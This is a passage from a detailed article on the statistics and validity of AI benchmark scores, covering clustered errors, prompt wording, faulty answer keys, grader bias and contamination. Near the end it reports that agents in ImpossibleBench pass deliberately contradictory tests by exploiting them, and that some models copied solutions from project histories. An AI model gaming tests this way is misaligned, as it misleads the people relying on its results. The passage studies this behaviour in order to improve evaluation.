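The sum covers every pair of tasks within the same cluster. If both scores in a pair tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If tasks in a cluster are no more alike than other tasks, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to its usual value. If all scores within each cluster are identical and the clusters are equal in size, each cluster counts as a single observation.

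Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H consist of questions about passages of text, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column shows how many independent tasks would be equally informative, calculated as the number of tasks divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Tasks | Clusters | Usual standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent tasks |
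|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information. If every cluster contains m tasks and any two scores within a cluster have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For MGSM, with m = 10, the measured ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28. A translated problem is therefore far from a duplicate, but translating each of 250 problems into nine more languages improves precision only as much as adding about 450 new problems would.

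The correction works only if the evaluator knows which tasks belong together and has enough clusters. For SWE-bench Verified, the obvious clusters are the 12 repositories. When Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis keeping each repository's tasks together, the estimated inflation of the leaders' score changed by less than 0.1 points. This is reassuring about the inflation estimate but much less so about the score itself. A repository that is hard for every system lowers all their scores together, so it can add a lot to the uncertainty of each score while hardly affecting the leader's advantage.

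### Many tasks in one format

Burnell and colleagues treat diversity as part of task quality. They ask for several tasks per faculty with different structures, such as multiple choice and open response, text and images, or single questions and multi-step problems. Quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower performance, they argue, for people as well as for AI systems.

A response format shared by every task acts like one cluster that contains the whole test. If every task is multiple choice, any effect of the format on the score is the same throughout, and no formula can detect it. According to Bean and colleagues' figures, about 58% of benchmarks use a single response format.

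The cost of this can be worked out. Suppose a system's average score varies between formats with a standard deviation of τ, and its scores within a format vary from task to task with a standard deviation of σ. A test with n tasks spread evenly over F randomly chosen formats has a standard error of

√(τ²/F + σ²/n).

If τ is 5 points and σ is 40, a test of 1,000 tasks in one format has a standard error of 5.2 points, although the usual formula gives only 1.3. A test of 200 tasks spread across five formats has a standard error of 3.6 points, so it measures the ability more precisely with a fifth as many tasks. This value of τ is invented, and an evaluator can estimate the real one only by testing in more than one format.

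A benchmark's content can be as narrow as its format. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) present a search tool that finds tasks relevant to a given use in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. They warn that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haikus, and that tests of "instruction-following" often cover an arbitrary mix of skills. A model may then look competent but fail at the part of the ability that a user needs.

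Designers of a diverse test must also decide how much of each kind of task to include. If a system solves 90% of multiple-choice tasks and 60% of open ones, it scores 75% on an even mix and 84% on a mix with four multiple-choice tasks for every open one. The mix of subjects also affects the score. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, so a version with more chemistry would have given lower scores. Test designers cannot easily balance such differences in advance, because the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

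### Intervals for small tests

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. But good tasks are expensive, and many tests of advanced abilities have only tens of them, which may be too few for this approximation. Large tests can have the same problem when evaluators report each part separately. FrontierMath, for example, divides about 300 mathematics problems into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

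Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual 95% interval on simulated evaluations with known true accuracies, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They generated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 tasks. Even with 100 tasks, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

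The usual standard error formula clearly fails for scores near 0% or 100%. If a system solves 28 of 30 tasks, or 93.3%, the standard error is √(0.933 × 0.067/30), or 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 84.4% to an impossible 102.3%. If the system solves all 30, the standard error is zero, which would wrongly imply that 30 tasks are enough to know its success rate with certainty.

The mistake lies in computing the standard error from the observed score as if it were the true accuracy. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the result. It keeps every value θ for which the observed score p lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that θ itself would produce:

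|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Solving this for θ, with z = 1.96, gives the interval

(p + z²/2n ± (z/2n) √(4np(1 − p) + z²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 28 out of 30, the centre is 0.884 and the half-width is 0.097, so the interval runs from 78.7% to 98.2%. A system with a true accuracy of 78.7% would have a standard error of 7.5 points, so the observed 93.3% is just within the range that chance could plausibly produce. The usual formula excludes a true accuracy of 78.7% because it uses a standard error of 4.6 points.

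Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts from the assumption that all accuracies between 0 and 1 are equally plausible and updates this with the results. After 28 right answers and 2 wrong ones, the plausibility of each accuracy follows a Beta(29, 3) distribution, and the interval contains the middle 95% of it. The two methods give nearly the same answer:

| Right answers out of 30 | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
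|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 53.6% to 86.4% | 52.1% to 83.3% | 52.0% to 83.3% |
| 28 | 84.4% to 102.3% | 78.7% to 98.2% | 78.6% to 98.0% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

Miller considers the central limit theorem adequate when a test has many tasks, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for thousands. But Bowyer and colleagues object to looking for a threshold above which it becomes safe, since the alternatives are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large tests. Their argument is convincing for right-or-wrong scores on independent tasks. The simple Wilson and Bayesian formulas do not apply when each task's score is an average over several runs, because that score can fall between right and wrong.

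Uncertainty is harder to estimate for small tests with clustered tasks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither the usual standard error nor Miller's clustered standard error produced intervals with the stated coverage when there were few tasks. A Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters differ did produce such intervals, but it had the advantage of assuming the same process that generated the data. When the researchers changed that process, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

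## How much do wording, answer keys and graders matter?

Adding tasks to a test does not remove errors that affect every task. Evaluators usually use the same instructions, set of answer keys and grader for the whole test. For recent models, switching between sensible wordings of the instructions typically changes a score by about a point. Faulty keys and tests are a bigger problem, since audits have found them in a sixth to a third of the tasks in some leading benchmarks. When grading takes judgment, the choice of grader can affect scores more than the choice of tasks.

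### Measuring the effect of wording

To measure sensitivity to wording, an evaluator writes several prompts that ask for the same thing, runs every task with each prompt and compares the average scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires the prompts to keep the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and marking rule. A prompt that changes one of these creates a different test.

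A new wording can make the whole test easier or harder. It can also help on some tasks and hurt on others. If the general shift has variance σ_w² across wordings and the task-specific effects have variance σ_tw², then using V wordings on n tasks adds

σ_w²/V + σ_tw²/(nV)

to the variance of the average score. The task-specific effects largely cancel out on a long test. The general shift does not depend on n at all, so only more wordings can reduce it.

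Messing tried four wordings on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between wordings. With 200 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 2.5 points, and including the wording raises it only to 2.6. With 10,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions would fall to 0.36 points, but the total would be about 0.8, twice what the usual formula gives. Averaging over four wordings would reduce the total to 0.5.

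### Why reported effects range from 76 points to one

The most quoted figure on wording is far larger, at up to 76 points of accuracy. It comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which compared LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on equivalent prompts that differed only in format, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label.

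This is the largest difference on any of 53 tasks. The median difference between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. The range of ten values is normally about three standard deviations, so this median corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. The range of four values is normally about two standard deviations, which gives 0.7 points for Messing's data. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from comparing a maximum with a typical result. Format could still change which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

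Answer extraction explains much of the remaining variation. On multiple-choice tasks, evaluators have often ignored what the model writes and scored only the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Sclar and colleagues used a method of this kind for their main results. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with grading by a language model that reads the whole answer. When Gemma-2 answered the science questions of ARC-Challenge under 12 prompts, the standard deviation of its accuracy between prompts was 28 points with the probability method and 0.5 points with the language-model grader. The grader also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the language-model grader's.

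Messing had a similar problem with a fifth MMLU prompt, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded this prompt, and wording then accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including the prompt and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70%. Such an error would seriously distort a published score, but we could infer little from it about the model's knowledge, because it comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the marking rule.

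Results on individual questions varied more than the averages. When people marked a sample of the answers Hua and colleagues collected, only 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 prompts. On GPQA-Diamond, the figure was 52%.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each problem about 20 times on average and had another model check that the answer stayed the same. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of problems in their original wording, 38.2% in every wording and 99.2% in at least one. The last two figures take the worst and best result for each problem, much like pass^k and pass@k, so 38.2% is not Phi-4's score under any one style of wording. A system with an independent 95.5% chance of solving each version would also get all 21 versions right on only 38% of problems. Some of the rewordings removed content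 or added ambiguity, and the researchers did not compare the checking model's decisions with human judgment.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, present stronger evidence that recent models remain sensitive to how questions are written. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the drop in score under the most harmful change of each type. Typos, missing words and spacing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting.

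They also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Any swap counts towards this figure, even one between models with almost equal scores. They estimate that wording accounts for up to half of a model's performance variance, but this estimate includes random variation between runs, because they ran each version only once. It also includes flips on individual questions that would largely cancel out in an average.

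Ku (2026) found in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* that prompt wording had almost no effect on models that reason before answering. Eight models answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions from an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. None showed a significant difference between prompts, and the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each moved by 0.2 points. One small model's scores had ranged from 53% to 70% across prompts on a smaller set of 77 questions, but its range was only 1.5 points on the large set, so most of the earlier difference was probably chance.

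| Source | What changed | Effect on the average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Format, open models and GPT-3.5 | Median range 7.5, largest 76 |
| Hua and colleagues | Instructions, Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge | Standard deviation 28 or 0.5, depending on the marking |
| Messing | Instructions, three models on MMLU | Range 1.4 |
| Ku | Instructions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 | Range 0.2 each |
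| Romanou and colleagues | Paraphrased questions, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Drops of 0.4 and 5.7 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos and spacing, same models | Drops of 6.5 and 9.3 |

The small effects come from changing the instructions around a question, and most of the larger recent ones come from changing or damaging the question itself. Reasoning probably also makes models less sensitive to wording, but it can't fully explain the small effects. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the average loss from three kinds of damage to the words fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The best models Ku tested also scored close to 100%, which left little room for their scores to change.

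Epoch AI, a research group, tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within chance variation for 198 questions. The effect of wording is harder to isolate for agents because their instructions come as part of the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

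### What a wrong answer key does

Suppose 6% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, so that the grader rejects right answers to those tasks. A perfect system can then score at most 94%. A system that truly solves 98% of tasks gets credit for 98% of the remaining 94%, or 92.1%, and one that solves 94% scores 88.4%. In general, if a share e of the keys is wrong and the true accuracy is p, then

observed score = (1 − e)p + m,

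where m is the share of all tasks on which the system gives the same wrong answer as the key. The example assumes that m is zero.

| True accuracy | Observed score | Share of apparent failures that are right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.0% | 6% |
| 94% | 88.4% | 48% |
| 98% | 92.1% | 75% |

Errors in the answer key matter little when systems are weak, because most of the answers marked wrong really are wrong. But for the best system in the table, three-quarters of the answers marked wrong are correct.

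In this example the gap between the two better systems shrinks from 4 points to 3.8, but their order stays the same. The order can change if one system tends to repeat the errors in the key. If the weaker system still solved 94% of the correctly keyed tasks but gave the key's wrong answer on two-thirds of the others, it would score 92.4% and move into first place. It might give those wrong answers because it had memorized the published key, or because it had learned the same misconception as the question's author.

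Filtering for difficulty makes wrong answer keys more common. Suppose 5% of candidate questions have wrong keys, leading models solve 80% of the others, and the test's developers keep only questions on which the models disagree with the key. Out of 1,000 candidates, they keep 190 questions with correct keys and almost all of the 50 with wrong keys, so about 21% of the questions in the finished test have wrong keys.

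### What audits have found

Humanity's Last Exam used such a filter. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, then did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

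*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later project, corrected flawed questions and retested several models. All of them scored much higher on the revised questions, with smaller gains on the full exam, where most questions had not changed. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also fell, dropping from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 on the revised questions. A wrong answer key makes justified confidence look like overconfidence, so it can distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy. But revising a question may also make it clearer or easier, which could explain some of the improvement.

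In programming benchmarks, automated tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

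The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the task description. One description specifies a tool for reading Python's type hints but never mentions the function name `get_annotation`, which the tests import. A working solution with a different function name fails. Other tests check for features beyond those described. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

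If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time (80.9%). That is not a strict limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, apparently helped by what it had learned about the software in training. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to miss tests that accept bad solutions.

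OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a panel of engineers identified 249 (34.1%). The faults included unfair tests, misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little. The engineers identified tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

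The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If they had failed every broken task, they could have scored at most 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers', so they must pass many of the broken tasks. These passes may reflect lenient tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements, or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. An evaluator therefore cannot recover the true score by dividing the observed one by 0.7. It is safer to repair or remove the faulty tasks and run the test again.

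### Tasks with more than one defensible answer

In the FutureHouse audit, 20% of answers depended on interpretation, so they are neither right nor wrong in the ordinary sense. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have two defensible answers and the key lists only one. System A solves all the clear tasks and picks the listed answer on half of the others, so it scores 90%. System B is equally able but happens to share the preferences of the key's author, so it scores 100%. The ten-point gap measures agreement with those preferences.

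Repeated runs reveal part of the problem, because A's answers change from run to run. They would not help with a system that always gives the answer missing from the key, because the ambiguity would then look exactly like a consistent lack of ability.

When a task has several defensible answers, an evaluator can accept them all, rewrite the task so that only one is defensible, or calculate the score twice, counting disputed answers first as wrong and then as right. For a system like A, the two scores would be 80% and 100%. This wide range shows how much the score depends on interpretation.

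Removing every ambiguous task would go too far, since real requests are often incomplete and a competent programmer can fill many gaps by reading the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewers tried to separate these gaps from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, but they did not always agree. The engineers' count of broken tasks differed from the agents' count by 49, almost 7% of the benchmark.

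### When graders make mistakes

A grader can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. If it accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong answers, a system with true accuracy p has an expected score of

ap + b(1 − p).

If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers (a) and 10% of wrong ones (b), a system that solves 80% of tasks scores 78%, and one that solves 60% scores 61%. The 20-point gap between them shrinks to 17 points. An evaluator who knows a and b can recover the true score by calculating (observed score − b)/(a − b). To estimate a and b, people have to mark a sample of the answers the grader marked.

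The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same for all systems. Suppose the weaker system writes more persuasively and the grader accepts 30% of its wrong answers. The weaker system then scores 69%, and the gap falls to nine points.

Even automated tests can fail a model for reasons unrelated to its answer. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on tasks they complete through a computer's command line, and found that up to 6% of tasks failed because of server errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned empty or cut-off replies, which lowered those models' scores.

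Graders have much more influence when no fixed rule defines a good answer. Messing studied this with AILuminate, a test of whether AI systems respond safely to hazardous requests. Three language models graded 141 responses from four systems. Messing estimated how much each part of the procedure contributed to the variance of the average safety rating, and did the same for scores on MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of graders.

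| Source of variance | Safety ratings | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% | none |
| Graders disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% | none |
| Graders reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% | none |
| Differences between items in the same category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Wording | below 0.5% | 2.7% |

The three components involving graders make up 73% of the variance in the safety ratings. Leaving out any one grader gave a total between 68% and 83%, so no single outlier explains the result, but three graders are too few for a precise estimate. The percentages are shares of the uncertainty, not measures of its total size. About 94% of ratings were "safe", and the graders disagreed about a small number of borderline responses.

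Messing calculates that using three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. A design with two more wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### A grader's preference for particular systems

A grader that is equally strict with every system lowers all scores without changing how the systems compare, but one that prefers a particular system's style distorts the comparison. Suppose system A is better than system B by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but the grader favors B by 0.3 points. With only a few tasks, either system may lead by chance. With unlimited tasks, B will lead by 0.1 points, and the evaluator will be very confident that B is the better system.

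Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the size of such preferences with 350,000 gradings of 42 systems, which consisted of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. For a test with n tasks, G graders and K gradings of each answer by each grader, the error variance in comparing systems is

σ_st²/n + σ_sg²/G + σ_stg²/(nG) + σ_e²/(nGK).

Here σ_st² is the variance from systems doing better on some tasks than others, σ_sg² comes from graders preferring particular systems, σ_stg² from graders' preferences on particular tasks, and σ_e² from random variation in grading. Only σ_sg²/G does not shrink as n grows. If σ_s² is the variance of the true differences between systems, the highest reliability that one grader can reach, even with unlimited tasks, is

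σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sg²).

A reliability of 1 would mean that differences in score reflect only true differences between systems, and researchers often ask for at least 0.8. The next table shows Anand's estimates for three public benchmarks of open-ended answers and for a set of tasks Anand chose because systems' scores on them varied widely. The panel of nine graders includes a deliberately weak model and an outdated one.

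| Tasks | Highest reliability with one grader, six current graders | Same, all nine graders | Graders needed for 0.8 with 30 tasks (six / nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5 / 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 3 / 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1 / 2 |
| Selected tasks | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1 / 2 |

A limit of 0.80 means that the standard deviation of the graders' preferences is half that of the true differences between systems. On MT-Bench, the estimated limit for one current grader is 0.798, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so Anand's conclusion that one such grader can never reach 0.8 is too definite. The formula does imply that a limit exists, however, and how high it is depends on which graders an evaluator considers acceptable. Evaluators who only want to know what one named panel prefers can treat its preferences as part of what they are measuring, but then they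 cannot claim that other competent graders would agree.

Changing the grading method can help more than adding tasks. Anand's figures in the table come from a general instruction to score each answer from 0 to 5. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for technical questions raised the limit from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched material, and reduced the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

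Asking graders which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score, raised the limit to 0.99. This estimate rests on only 11 systems, but the low end of its interval, 0.93, is higher than nearly all the estimates for scoring answers one at a time. Comparing pairs introduces a different bias, because graders favor whichever answer they see first. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That difference is larger than the median improvement claimed in 53 published pairwise comparisons, which was 7.0 points. Evaluators can balance out this bias by presenting every pair in both orders, but Anand found that only about 16% of the papers checked controlled for order.

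Using several graders does not remove a preference that they all share. Kishore (2026) shows this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated ratings of requests written by learners of English. Repeated gradings by one model with one prompt agree almost perfectly, at 0.93, but their reliability is only 0.74 once other models and wordings count as equally acceptable. Averaging over three models and four wordings raises reliability to 0.93. Kishore also gave all three models a preference for long answers, which none of the usual agreement measures reveals. The averaged ratings still correlate at 0.88 with those of human raters. The bias appears only when Kishore compares the gap between machine and human ratings with the length of each answer. Because the data are simulated, they do not show how strong this preference is in real graders. An evaluator can find out by having people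 rate some of the same answers and checking whether the gap between machine and human ratings grows with length.

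## Does the test measure the ability it names?

A test can have clear tasks, a correct answer key and unbiased graders and still measure the wrong ability. For example, a reasoning test may mostly measure what a system has memorized. None of the intervals calculated so far would reveal this.

### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists developed construct validity because they had the same problem with testing people. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity matters when no observable outcome or agreed set of tasks fully defines the attribute, as with anxiety. It matters little for a typing test given to typists, because the test is a sample of their work.

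In their main example, Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who calls it a test of anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. They then imagine that scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims. These results support the claim that the test measures anxiety and are evidence against the claim that it measures ambition.

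Validating a test in this sense means testing a theory. The theory predicts which measurements should correlate and which should not, and the data may contradict it. For example, if a benchmark measures reasoning, scores should barely change when someone renames the characters in the puzzles.

### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe four levels of measurement. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "reasoning". The systematized concept is an explicit definition, which states what observable behavior counts as evidence and how to combine that evidence. The measurement instrument is the set of procedures used to apply the definition, such as marking rules and methods of averaging. The measurements are the resulting scores.

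Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning define it differently. MATH focuses on problem-solving, while FrontierMath focuses on what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Evaluators can also count correct final answers, correct steps or unnecessary steps, and a system may do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept, such as reasoning, to a test, without first defining the concept precisely. This makes disputes hard to settle. A critic who denies that a benchmark measures reasoning may reject its implicit definition, believing that right answers without sound steps should not count. Or the critic may accept the definition but think the answers are too easy to guess. Tasks with answers that are harder to guess would address only the second objection.

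The paper lists several kinds of evidence for validity, and two are especially useful for abilities. Scores should agree with other sound measures of the same ability (convergent validity), and they should not correlate with unrelated factors (discriminant validity). Some mathematics scores fail the second check because they correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data.

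Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the 445 benchmark articles they reviewed defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. They found that 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment, and two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

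### When the test also requires other abilities

Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people take the test. If students often fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score is weaker evidence that they are bad at mathematics. A researcher who used this method on a US Navy aptitude test found that it required both spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning.

GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step reasoning, but its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest letting systems answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program then evaluates, so that a slip in arithmetic does not count as a failure of reasoning. Of the benchmarks in their review, 21.1% require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and producing that format can itself be difficult.

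Formatting requirements can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A reasons correctly on 90% of tasks and gets the format right 80% of the time, while system B reasons correctly on 80% and gets the format right 95% of the time. If formatting errors are independent of reasoning errors, A scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and B scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. To detect this, an evaluator can test formatting separately on tasks that need no reasoning, or let the systems retry after a formatting error.

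### When a shortcut is enough

Shortcuts have the opposite effect, because they let a system succeed without the ability. For example, GPT-5.6 answered the law questions correctly half the time with the question text hidden. Hiding the text exposed the shortcut, because if a system still does well without information that the ability requires, its score must partly reflect something else.

*ImpossibleBench* applies a similar check to programming. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the automated tests so that they contradict the instructions. For instance, an agent is told to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but the test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass comes from exploiting the test. Five models, including GPT-5 and o3, passed between 39% and 76% of the time. These rates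 do not apply to ordinary tasks, where an agent that can solve the problem has less reason to cheat, but they show that passing the tests is not enough to establish that an agent did what was asked.

### When the answers were in the training data

Contamination turns a test of reasoning into a test of memory to varying degrees. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes models that have seen the test questions from models that have only seen many similar ones. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may still need to reason to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

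Learning is hard to separate from contamination, since people also improve by practicing. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Gulliksen's rule for coaching, which says that a test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their test results, but a poor one if it improves only the test results. By this standard, training a model on similar problems is harmless as long as the gains carry over to new kinds of problems.

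Some evidence of exposure is direct. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

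*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tries to measure the effect on scores. It tested four base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model received several solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the benchmark's next questions and answers in order, and once reproduced a typo. It recited 96.3% of the tasks in the programming test HumanEval with their reference solutions, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

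The paper then recalculated the scores, marking every leaked task wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost 1.3, 1.5 and 5.0 points.

This correction is too harsh to estimate ability, because a model may be able to solve a task it has also memorized. The published figures also give ERNIE's accuracy on the tasks that did not leak, which is the corrected score divided by those tasks' share of the test.

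| Benchmark | Leaked tasks | Original score | Score with leaked tasks marked wrong | Accuracy on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (only 6 tasks) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE solved about 92% of the leaked GSM8K tasks and 86% of the others. This small gap means that either memorization added much less to its scores than the correction suggests, or ERNIE was also trained on the tasks it did not reproduce. The second is quite possible, because the paper counted a task as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and answer.

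Other detection methods also miss contamination. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a language model to search the web for a benchmark's questions. It was right about 86% of the questions it flagged as contaminated, but it missed many contaminated questions. Models tended to score higher on flagged questions, although questions that appear online may also be easier. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing copies of a test from the training data may leave behind paraphrases, partial solutions and discussions of the questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper skeptical of AI, cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method. Failure to detect contamination is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

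### Comparing old tasks with new ones

A more informative check is to change the tasks and see whether models still score as well. MaxxBench's developers did this with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, changing the requirements or the starting code and updating the tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

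Drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two versions were unrelated sets of 89 tasks with one run each, the standard error of the difference would be below 7 points. Matched tasks and repeated runs should make the standard error smaller.

However, the modified tasks may just be harder. Scores on the rebuilt ImageNet test fell considerably, even though the researchers who built it tried to copy the original procedure. To check for a difference in difficulty, researchers can run an older model, trained before the original tasks were published, on both versions. If the older model drops by 5 points and a newer one by 15, memorized solutions or training aimed at this type of task could explain about 10 points of the newer model's drop.

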